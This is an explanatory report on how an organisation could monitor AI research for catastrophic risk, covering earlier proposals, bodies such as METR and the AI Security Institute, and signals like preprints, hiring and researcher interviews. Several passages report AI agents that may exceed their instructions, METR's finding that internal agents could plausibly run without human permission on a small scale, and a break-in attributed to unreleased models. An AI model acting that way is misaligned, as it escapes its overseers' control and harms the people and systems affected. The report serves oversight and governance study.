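# Monitoring AI research for catastrophic risk through contact with researchers and laboratories

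## What would an organisation that watches AI research do?

An organisation that monitors AI research for catastrophic risk would follow research in companies, universities and elsewhere, stay in contact with the researchers, judge which work could lead to catastrophe, and warn somebody who can respond. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. People have suggested versions of this organisation since about 2017. As of December 2026, several bodies do parts of this work, but none does all of it.

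A *research monitor* is an organisation that follows AI research, judges its risks and keeps in contact with the people who do it. It would follow *research lines*, which are sustained efforts by one or more groups to make a particular technical idea work, such as a new training method or a new architecture (the basic design of a model before training). A research line is narrower than a field such as computer vision, lasts longer than a single paper, and can involve several laboratories at once. Some of these laboratories belong to *frontier developers*, the companies and other groups building AI systems that are among the most capable of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In AI safety, "monitoring" can also mean supervising a running AI system, which is a very different job.

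### One research line seen from four sides

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, including building the next AI systems. People worry that it could create a feedback loop in which better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones, leaving the people who should check each system less and less time to do so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has examined Anthropic in four ways that all bear on this line of research, so the company is a convenient example.

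METR tests what frontier models can do autonomously. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one of these tests, an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026. Such a test requires an existing model. It could show that the model can finish a piece of research unaided, but it would not show what Anthropic's researchers are trying next.

METR also audits Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

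Monitoring can also mean supervising the AI agents at work inside the company. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, defines a system's "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what the system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Supervisors want to catch an agent when it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, preferably as it happens. METR has red-teamed Anthropic's arrangements for this, attacking them to find weak points.

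One way to watch AI research is to measure how much AI is speeding it up, as a small METR team did at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase, about 80% of which was tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

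One of these four kinds of scrutiny can reveal a problem that the others do not. The line of research could move twice as fast as anyone had planned for, even if every model passed its tests, every statement in the Risk Report was accurate and every agent kept to its instructions.

Most outside scrutiny has so far consisted of testing models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the governance think tank GovAI, says that third-party evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces before a model's deployment. That may be too late for some dangers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, an October 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Lead time is what matters to a research monitor. It is the interval between the first reliable sign that a research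 line is dangerous and the point at which nobody can steer or stop it, and waiting for a finished model uses up part of that time.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are probably the closest anyone has come to monitoring research inside a frontier developer, but they covered only a small part of what a research monitor would do. METR examined one line of research at one company, and it knew beforehand which line to examine because people have worried about self-improving AI for decades. A research monitor would also have to find lines of research that nobody has yet thought to worry about.

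### Where the idea came from

Two early suggestions together cover most of what a research monitor would do. Both came from an online discussion, around 2017, about what the community concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the general abilities of a person) ought to look like. In a few sentences, one participant proposed an organisation that would find out the current state of AGI research and inform its members. It would be "solution agnostic", with no favoured method of making AGI safe, and the participant ruled out a research institute because it would have conflicts of interest. The organisation would look past mainstream AI to emerging work elsewhere, publish summaries and perhaps keep an AGI counterpart to the Doomsday Clock, the dial on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. The other suggestion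 was for a body that would regularly survey AI researchers and students on safety and study how best to engage with them.

One respondent argued that the communities were already well connected, since leading machine-learning researchers had come to a conference on the subject. The proposer answered that machine learning was probably not the only work that mattered. The objection deserves more credit than it got, because people who know each other and talk are the cheapest alternative to a new organisation. But nobody in an informal network is responsible for noticing what the conversation leaves out. The original suggestion also doesn't specify who would act on the summaries.

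A much fuller plan came in August 2021 from Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They wanted governments to do the watching, because governments kept learning about AI by convening experts when something had already gone wrong or changed, which was too slow. They distinguished measurement, gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means repeating the measurement so that changes show up. And they were specific about what to measure:

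- Attention, by bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publications. Computer vision, for instance, made up 31.7% of AI preprints in 2020, while robotics and machine learning had grown fastest over the previous five years.
- Progress, by results on standard tests such as ImageNet for image recognition and SuperGLUE for language. Where no good test exists, experts can read the papers directly, which takes more skill and often less money.
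- Inputs, such as the size of datasets, funding, and the computing power that each published result required. Whittlestone and Clark thought that inputs might sometimes give earlier warning than performance does.

The measures are more informative in combination. A subfield with fast progress and few papers may be a neglected opportunity, while one with many papers and scores that aren't improving is probably stuck. If tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, a government could put money into defence before the gap became a crisis.

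These measures are too coarse for monitoring catastrophic risk. Paper counts show where many researchers have already gone, so a dangerous research line with two groups and half a dozen papers would not show up in them. Tracking computing power identifies the developers likely to build the most capable systems, but it would miss an idea that was dangerous because it needed less computing power. An expert reader could catch both, but only by knowing what a dangerous idea looks like, and that knowledge is much harder to supply than a database.

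Catastrophe was not Whittlestone and Clark's main subject. Early warning is the last of six uses they give for the data, which also include checking that systems comply with regulation and comparing countries' AI strengths. None of the eight pilot projects they propose is designed to find research that could lead to catastrophe. The projects include a survey of whom AI datasets leave out, competitions to measure progress in areas like industrial robots, a national record of harms from AI systems, and a tally of who controls the talent, data and computing power.

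Two of their design choices matter for everything that came later. First, they wanted governments to have only the access an ordinary customer could get, not privileged access to companies' internal work, although they allowed that some security monitoring might involve confidential exchanges with industry. This position was easier to hold in 2021, when AI researchers posted so much of their work openly, than it is now. Second, they proposed beginning with projects that some part of government has already asked for, because they thought their plan could naturally fail if a government paid for a "measurement body" that never quite connects to the officials who make decisions. That is sensible advice for a statistics office, but it would steer a research monitor away from dangers nobody has heard of, since no department would be asking about them.

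In 2025 a grantmaker in AI safety included an "AI lab monitor" in a list of ten projects that someone should start. The monitor could be an independent organisation or, if necessary, one very good person. It would mostly audit companies, checking whether they follow their own safety policies, examining their safeguards and corporate structure, and scrutinising their plans for periods of rapid progress. It might also issue quarterly scorecards.

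The plan for its first months, however, would suit a research monitor almost unchanged. The founder would set up feeds for companies' blog posts, papers and job advertisements, write a few short analyses to learn what readers use, build relationships with current and former employees, and find outlets such as a newsletter or journalists who cover AI. A company that starts advertising jobs in an unfamiliar specialism may reveal a new research line before any paper appears. The plan also includes continuously updated literature reviews, but these would cover AI safety research, which is mostly not where a monitor would look for danger.

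### The case in four premises

None of these proposals contains a complete argument that a research monitor would make catastrophe less likely. Such an argument needs four premises.

1. Outsiders can notice a dangerous research line early.
2. They can judge how dangerous it is.
3. They can hold that knowledge without doing more harm than good.
4. Somebody can act on a warning, and will.

The case fails if any one of its four premises is false. A monitor prevents nothing if it foresees a danger but has no one to warn, or if governments listen to it but it can't recognise dangerous ideas. The premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why an argument can be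 doubtful even when each step sounds likely.

The premises also have to hold for the same research line. Noticing work that universities publish doesn't help if the only people who would act on a warning are officials with influence over just three or four companies. But the premises don't have to hold for every line. A monitor that missed nine dangerous lines and helped to stop a tenth might have been well worth its budget.

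They also conflict with one another. The earlier a monitor looks at a line of research, the less evidence there is about where it leads, but waiting for evidence leaves less time to act. People must be told of a warning before they can act on it, and telling them can do harm. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. One form, the attention hazard, arises when drawing attention to an idea shows others that it is worth pursuing. A list of the most dangerous lines of AI research would also be a list of the most powerful ones, and a competitor might pay well for it.

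Research automation at Anthropic illustrates how uneven the premises can be in practice. It was easy to notice but hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. The case also raised the problem of holding knowledge safely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation may be true even if Anthropic also had commercial motives.

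If a premise fails, so does the case for a research monitor as a protection against catastrophe. An organisation that could notice and judge risks but never get anyone to act might still inform voters or help safety researchers choose their problems, but it would need a different justification and probably a smaller budget.

### Who does parts of the job now

The largest existing effort is the UK's AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and whose mission includes monitoring the "fast-moving landscape of AI development". The institute's *Our Research Agenda* organises this work into six risk domains, including cyber misuse, dual-use science (work that can serve good or harmful ends) and autonomous systems. Staff look for new risks and regularly discuss present and future ways of controlling AI systems with frontier developers and other researchers. This is research monitoring,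 but the institute based its first public overview of where frontier AI was heading on two years of testing models, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) explains. The institute keeps part of its methods and objectives confidential, so it may follow lines of research more closely than outsiders can tell. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on goodwill for access to models before release, because it has no legal power to compel that access. An incident in August 2026 led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work.

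Among bodies outside government whose work is public, METR has the deepest access to AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to the most capable models they used internally but had not released. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI and on trends in the pace of progress. METR assessed the companies rather than single models, and designed the assessment to be repeated. It examined only whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made such an operation hard to shut down. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of an employee.

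The European Union has the only body in this group with a formal power to raise an alarm. Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, advises the Commission's AI Office. A simple majority of the panel can issue a "qualified alert", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must concern a general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks. The model must pose a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk, and the alert must give a contact point for the model's provider. A line of research spread over two universities and a start-up has no provider, so the panel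 cannot issue an alert about it until it produces a model.

The International AI Safety Report works more slowly. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, leads it. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) credit the report with giving governments a shared account of the science, but note that its first version relied solely on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. A second full edition appeared in February 2026.

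Two smaller kinds of effort use public material. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks computing power, algorithmic progress and other quantities much like those on Whittlestone and Clark's list. There are also one-person projects such as AI Lab Watch, in which Zach Stein-Perlman assessed companies' safety practices. Such projects cost little and can be very good, but they continue only while that person stays interested.

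| Body | What it watches | Access | For whom | Sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Advanced models and safeguards, by risk domain | Models before release, by consent; talks with developers | UK and allied governments; developers | December 2026 |
| METR | Models, companies' risk claims, internal use of AI | Internal models, staff and data, by agreement | The public | November 2026 |
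| Epoch AI | Computing power, algorithms, capabilities | Mostly public data | Anyone | November 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Published science on advanced AI | Published sources | Governments | February 2026 |
| EU scientific panel | General-purpose AI models | Information requests through the Commission | AI Office and national authorities | Appointed June 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety practices | Public material | Anyone | Running in 2025; later status uncertain |

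Nearly everything in the second column is a model, a company or a published result. The exception is METR's study of research automation, which covered one famous research line at one company. No body in the table has the ongoing task of following research lines across companies and universities, considering what would happen if each one worked, and keeping up with the people involved as they change employers. Small groups are covered least. A start-up with an unusual architecture has no large model for testers to evaluate, and auditors of frontier developers may never notice it.

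Most plans for new oversight would not fill the gap in monitoring AI research. GovAI recommend embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer for a time with access to its staff and internal systems. These would start with three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out ten gaps in the control of AI. The closest to research monitoring concerns the internal deployment and training of models.

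The gap may do no harm when a danger arrives with a product, such as a model that helps its users make weapons. Model testers will probably catch the danger once there is a system to test, and they will have far better evidence than a research monitor would have had. The gap is much more likely to do harm in research automation, where an internal model can speed up the building of its successor for months before an outside tester sees either of them.

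## How much of frontier AI research can be seen from outside the laboratories?

Outsiders can see most AI research by universities and small groups, because those researchers want their work to be read. They can also see much of the work of Chinese developers that release their models. They see much less of the research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. News from those companies is mostly about finished models and what they can do, but a research monitor needs to know which methods the researchers are trying.

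### The public traces

The best public source is still the preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. It gives the method, the results and the names of the people involved, and a specialist can often judge from it what would follow if the method worked at a larger scale. But few authors write up their failures, and a company can withhold a paper until competitors have found the same result. Conference programmes show which topics a field is turning to, but they come out several months after authors submit their papers.

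Published code lets outsiders check that a method works. Open weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, let them run the model, test it and inspect its architecture. Neither shows which experiments the developer abandoned, and weights alone show very little about how it trained the model.

Job advertisements can reveal a new line of research before any paper does, but they tend to be vague, and companies often approach the best-known researchers privately. AI agents also now do some of the work, so a new line of research may need hardly any new staff.

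Staff moves are most informative when several colleagues move together. If four co-authors join the same company within a few months and then stop publishing, they are probably continuing their research there, but one person changing jobs may only want higher pay. The Information, a technology news outlet, keeps databases of organisation charts, AI chips and data centres, so a monitor could buy some of this information instead of collecting it.

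Patents come too late to be much use, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. A developer may also prefer to keep a valuable training method secret, since a patent has to explain the invention.

Data centres are the hardest part of frontier AI research to hide. Big sites need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of them. Together with records of chip purchases, these pictures indicate who could train a very large model and roughly when. But they don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new kind of model or to answer customers' questions.

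### Detecting a surge by counting papers

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to use conference papers as an early-warning system. They collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 for the main programmes of five leading conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning generally). They used software to pick out key phrases from titles and authors' keywords and to merge variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". They then counted each topic's papers per year across the five conferences.

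A study of conference papers found that big topics often arrive in jumps. A topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years, which the study calls a topical phase transition. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their key phrases through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, went from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, grew from about 138 papers to 1,202 over the whole period studied, without any jump.

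To test whether they could see a jump coming, they needed a mechanical definition of one. A topic "explodes" if its highest annual count in 2023–2025 is at least three times its count in 2022. Their early-warning signature has four criteria, and a topic must meet all of them:

- Recency: the topic first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Acceleration: its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two most recent years.
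- Spread: it appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- Scale: it had between 5 and 300 papers a year, enough to rule out noise but fewer than an established topic has.

Khanbayov and Kurban set these thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, applied them to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022, and checked which had exploded by 2025. The signature flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30 that exploded.

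- Precision (flagged topics that exploded): 19/71 ≈ 27%
- Recall (exploding topics that the signature flagged): 19/30 ≈ 63%
- Base rate (all topics that exploded): 30/223 ≈ 13.5%

A flagged topic was therefore about twice as likely to grow explosively as one picked at random. That would help an analyst decide what to read first, which is all Khanbayov and Kurban claim for it. The method missed some topics, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which grew 4.4-fold but had been around too long to count as recent.

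The result is probably weaker than it looks. The definition of an explosion uses raw paper counts, and the five conferences together grew about 2.3-fold, from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025. A topic could therefore triple its count by increasing its share of the field by only about a third. The test was also less blind than it sounds. Although the thresholds came from early data, Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after examining five past surges, including large language models and a graphics technique that first appeared in significant numbers in 2024.

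Applied to the 2025 papers, the signature flags 126 topics. If the old hit rate held, about 34 of them would take off. The topics that Khanbayov and Kurban recommend watching until 2028 include:

- reasoning and test-time compute, which means letting a model work for longer before it answers;
- agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks on their own;
- multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text;
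- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up before answering;
- world models, learned simulations of an environment that an agent can use for planning.

The paper counts in the list rise only after the advances they reflect. The count for "reasoning" went from 47 papers in 2024 to 216 in 2025, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. By the time anybody could count the 2025 papers, reasoning models were ordinary products. The surge in language-model papers likewise came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. An attentive reader could have noticed the progress in language models much earlier. The paper counts showed no dramatic change until 2023, but *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), by the governance researchers Levin and Maas, called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 perhaps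 the most startling AI advance of the previous year.

Accepted papers therefore reveal a research line too late if it begins inside a frontier developer. They may reveal it early enough if it begins in universities, since the five past surges came on average about two years after the topic first appeared at scale. Including preprints and workshop papers, which the study left out, would probably add some months of warning. But the two years are measured to when a topic becomes popular, which may be long before or long after it becomes dangerous. The flagged topics also include mechanistic interpretability, which many people study to make AI safer.

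### Counting projects instead

An older approach was to list the projects themselves. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, twice tried to find every project in the world working to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 in 37 countries.

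The researchers searched public material, going through the field's specialist journal and conference proceedings and running keyword searches on Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. In 2020 they also searched the start-up database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if they found any sign of work on it from the previous three years. They recorded each project's institution, country, military connections, goals, engagement with safety, size and openness with code. About half of the 2020 projects published code, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest.

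Fitzgerald and her colleagues also used the wider search to recount 2017, and found 70 projects that had been active that year. The first census had missed at least 25 of them, more than a third. Some had not been publicly visible in 2017, so a more thorough search at the time would not have found them. Ecologists can use the overlap between two surveys to estimate how many animals both missed, but that method doesn't work for these two lists of projects because the second search started from the first one's results.

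Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out projects that did only deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they declared that they were trying to build AGI. There were too many such projects to review individually, so the exclusion was sensible, but it made the census depend on how people described their own aims. A monitor would have to include dangerous research however its developers described it. The list also went out of date quickly. Its four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research efforts in Lausanne, and Anthropic did not exist yet.

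### What frontier developers hold back

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and set a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. A monitor could tolerate that delay, but it can't use papers that are never published.

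The gap between internal and public models also seems to have become large. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. The sources are anonymous and Mills doesn't measure the gap, but there are public signs of it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models were also responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

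Those signs are evidence of what the models can do, but a monitor could learn very little from them about how the companies built the models. Official disclosures have the same limitation. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers an August report in which Anthropic described Model 2, an internal model that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions of models that it doesn't intend to release. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. A new research line would probably start in an exploratory version that nobody outside the company has heard of.

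A developer can get high marks for transparency and still reveal little about its research. In one set of safety grades reported by Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI received As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment and governance, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai failed the category on safety frameworks because they publish none. Yet DeepSeek releases model weights and papers explaining its methods, and other leading Chinese developers have increasingly released open models. A research monitor would learn more about new methods from a developer like DeepSeek than from one that publishes an excellent safety policy but keeps its training methods secret. This openness is also voluntary, and a developer that gets ahead may end it.

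### When silence is a clue

Sometimes the absence of papers is informative. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered spontaneous fission two years earlier, looked through foreign journals for work on nuclear fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that all three countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

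Flyorov was right about the British and Americans, but people can make too much of the story. His letter to Stalin was not enough to start the small Soviet programme that began around the end of 1942. It came from pressure from scientists together with intelligence reports, according to an archivist's note to a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director. German physicists were indeed studying fission, but they never came close to a bomb, and Flyorov couldn't tell from the journals how far anyone had got. Silence can also have more ordinary causes than secrecy. Soviet physicists found it suspicious that no Americans responded to the discovery of spontaneous fission, but JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler was reason enough not to reply.

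Silence is only good evidence if it would otherwise be unusual. Suppose a monitor gives a research line a 5% chance of having become dangerous, and thinks that a group with such a result would stop publishing 90% of the time. If other groups stop publishing with probability *q*, the chance of danger after a silence is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + *q* × 0.95).

If only 5% of other groups go quiet, a silence raises the estimate from 5% to about 49%. If 70% of them go quiet anyway, because the idea failed or has commercial value, the estimate rises only to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but fission research in 1942 resembled the first case, and frontier AI companies in 2026 are much closer to the second. Flyorov's method should still work on a university group or an open developer that has always published and then stops.

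Levin and Maas suggest watching what well-informed organisations do as well as what they publish. A laboratory that suddenly wants vastly more money may have found a way to use it, and a government that abruptly turns nationalistic about AI research may have learned something. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, which they counted as evidence against AGI being within reach of a crash programme. Spending passed that level long ago, so it no longer helps distinguish one research line from another. They also inferred from the lack of persistent rumours that no government had begun a secret megaproject. That inference seems fair for a project with thousands of staff, and the number of people who spoke to Mills suggests that employees of AI companies do talk. But a group of six friends might generate no rumours.

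### A few people and one graphics card

Research by a small group with a new method and hardly any hardware would be the hardest to spot in time. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) will probably come from research like this (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He argues that human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. He reasons that the algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that the same brain design has coped with farming, science and rockets.

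Byrnes guesses that a machine version could learn from scratch on something like one consumer gaming GPU. He thinks it might take zero to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years in two years, which is also about the longest he expects this stage to last.

The research in this scenario could all be public. Byrnes thinks that the relevant researchers are working with toy models and posting their papers and code online. Their work looks unimportant, and may continue to until almost no lead time is left. He doubts that the developers would use early versions even internally, so product testers would never see them. He also complains that many of these researchers sincerely describe their work in terms that suggest safety, such as "robustness" and "controllability", so a monitor who sorted papers by keyword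 could classify the most dangerous ones as safety research.

Critics usually object that serious projects need so much computing power that people would notice them. Recent progress has mostly depended on scale. Several alternatives to the transformer have only roughly matched it, which suggests that a clever architecture doesn't remove the need for big data centres. Levin and Maas add that the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project all required large-scale engineering. Even a better algorithm might need a lot of expensive trial and error before it worked. By Byrnes's own estimate, more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and think that language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

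This objection is convincing for language models and their close descendants, but weaker for methods nobody has invented yet, because the cost of scaling up one kind of system is poor evidence about the cost of scaling up another. Hardware is also getting cheaper. In 2025 it cost around $200,000 to do a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and a start-up could spend that much without attracting attention.

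Events since 2025 have weakened a different part of Byrnes's argument. He expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a good programming tool. But a language model has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which he had used as an example of how a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time despite large rewards. This makes it more likely that a frontier developer's own models will find the next method. Outsiders could then still count the company's data centres, but only its staff would know about the method.

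### Rival states have the same trouble

Even governments, which can use spies and satellites, may see too little of frontier AI research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the United States and China deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country could reliably observe the other's progress.

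Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to AI progress, because a new algorithm or architecture could matter just as much. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence services to report in time, and they would have many laboratories to watch, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying is itself provocative, because a state that can watch a rival's research closely can probably steal it. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American officials might think it was racing to build superintelligence. They might also miss a powerful new architecture altogether.

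Arnold's best example is DeepSeek-R1, which cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 shows that watching chips is not enough, but it is a poor example of secrecy, because DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1 eleven months earlier, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. A careful reader of that paper would have known about the method, though perhaps not how well it would work. Much of the surprise arose because too few people read DeepSeek's papers, and a research monitor could fix that fairly cheaply.

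Surprises may become more common. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the engineer Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that when AI makes experiments faster and cheaper, researchers will spend less effort refining known architectures and more exploring new ones. Secrecy also keeps policy analysts from finding out how much their own side knows.

A research monitor would see less than an intelligence service does, but its mistakes would also do much less harm. A government that misreads a chip purchase might attack a data centre, whereas a monitor that made the same mistake would waste a few weeks of an analyst's time or ask someone who works there an awkward question.

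## What can relationships with researchers and developers reveal?

People who work at a frontier developer know which experiments failed last month and which idea their managers have just given a lot more computing power. A research monitor can learn some of this by getting to know them. The contact can range from a conversation at a conference to a desk inside the company. Closer contact usually gives better evidence, but it also gives the developer more control over what the monitor sees and publishes.

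### Informal conversation

A well-connected person who goes to the right workshops can find out which ideas researchers are excited about, which published results nobody has managed to reproduce, and whether a paper that looks minor is important. Hearing about failures is especially useful because they seldom appear in papers. In return, researchers get news of other groups, a listener who understands their work, and sometimes an introduction to a future colleague.

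AI researchers seem to talk fairly freely. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would keep their most capable systems to themselves. Some pointed out that insiders leak milestones and that the field has a culture of boasting.

A monitor can easily count the same rumour more than once. Suppose the monitor gives a rumour a 5% chance of being true, and thinks that anyone is three times as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent reports would raise the chance to about 59%. If all three people heard the rumour from the same engineer, their reports count as only one, and the chance is about 14%. The monitor therefore has to ask where each person heard it, although people are often especially reluctant to say.

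Nearly all staff at frontier developers have signed confidentiality agreements, and under American trade-secrets law a monitor that persuades someone to break one may itself be liable. A careful monitor would discuss only opinions, published work and general trends, and would stop a researcher who began to explain an unpublished training method. This protects both of them, but it makes informal contact more useful for choosing what to investigate than for learning what a laboratory is doing.

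### Anonymous interviews

An interviewer who puts the same questions to everyone can compare the answers, and anonymity lets people disagree with their employers. In the fullest recent example, Field and his colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI research automation in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a frontier developer, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

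The team invited 182 people and found its 25 participants in three ways:

- Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", a self-sustaining cycle in which AI builds ever better AI.
- Eight came from workshops at the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, on subjects such as self-improving models.
- Ten came through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom the interviewers asked to recommend people who might disagree with them.

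Participants could skip any question, check their quotations before publication, and change or withdraw their answers within 48 hours. The team replaced names with numbers, generalised details that might identify someone, and promised to delete the transcripts when the research was complete. Even so, an appendix names the university of one participant whom the main table describes only as a PhD student. In such a small field, a job title, a university and an unusual opinion may be enough for a colleague to guess who spoke. A monitor that interviewed people about sensitive work would need someone to check for such slips before publication.

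Twenty of the 25 participants named AI research automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other risk worse. In 17 transcripts, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

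The abstract also reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The detailed results give a smaller figure, which is safer to quote. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances, such as the company's culture.

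The interviewees' reasons are more informative than the count. As reasons for secrecy, twelve transcripts mention the danger of helping competitors and ten mention scarce computing power, since a chip that is answering customers' questions can't run experiments. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' pay. As a reason against secrecy, ten transcripts mention the need to please investors and earn revenue. A start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because laboratories had to raise another $20 billion every year. About a year later, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were having the same argument, so a monitor that took the interviews seriously would have expected it.

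Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers also said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while one PhD student feared that academics who raised it would look like crackpots.

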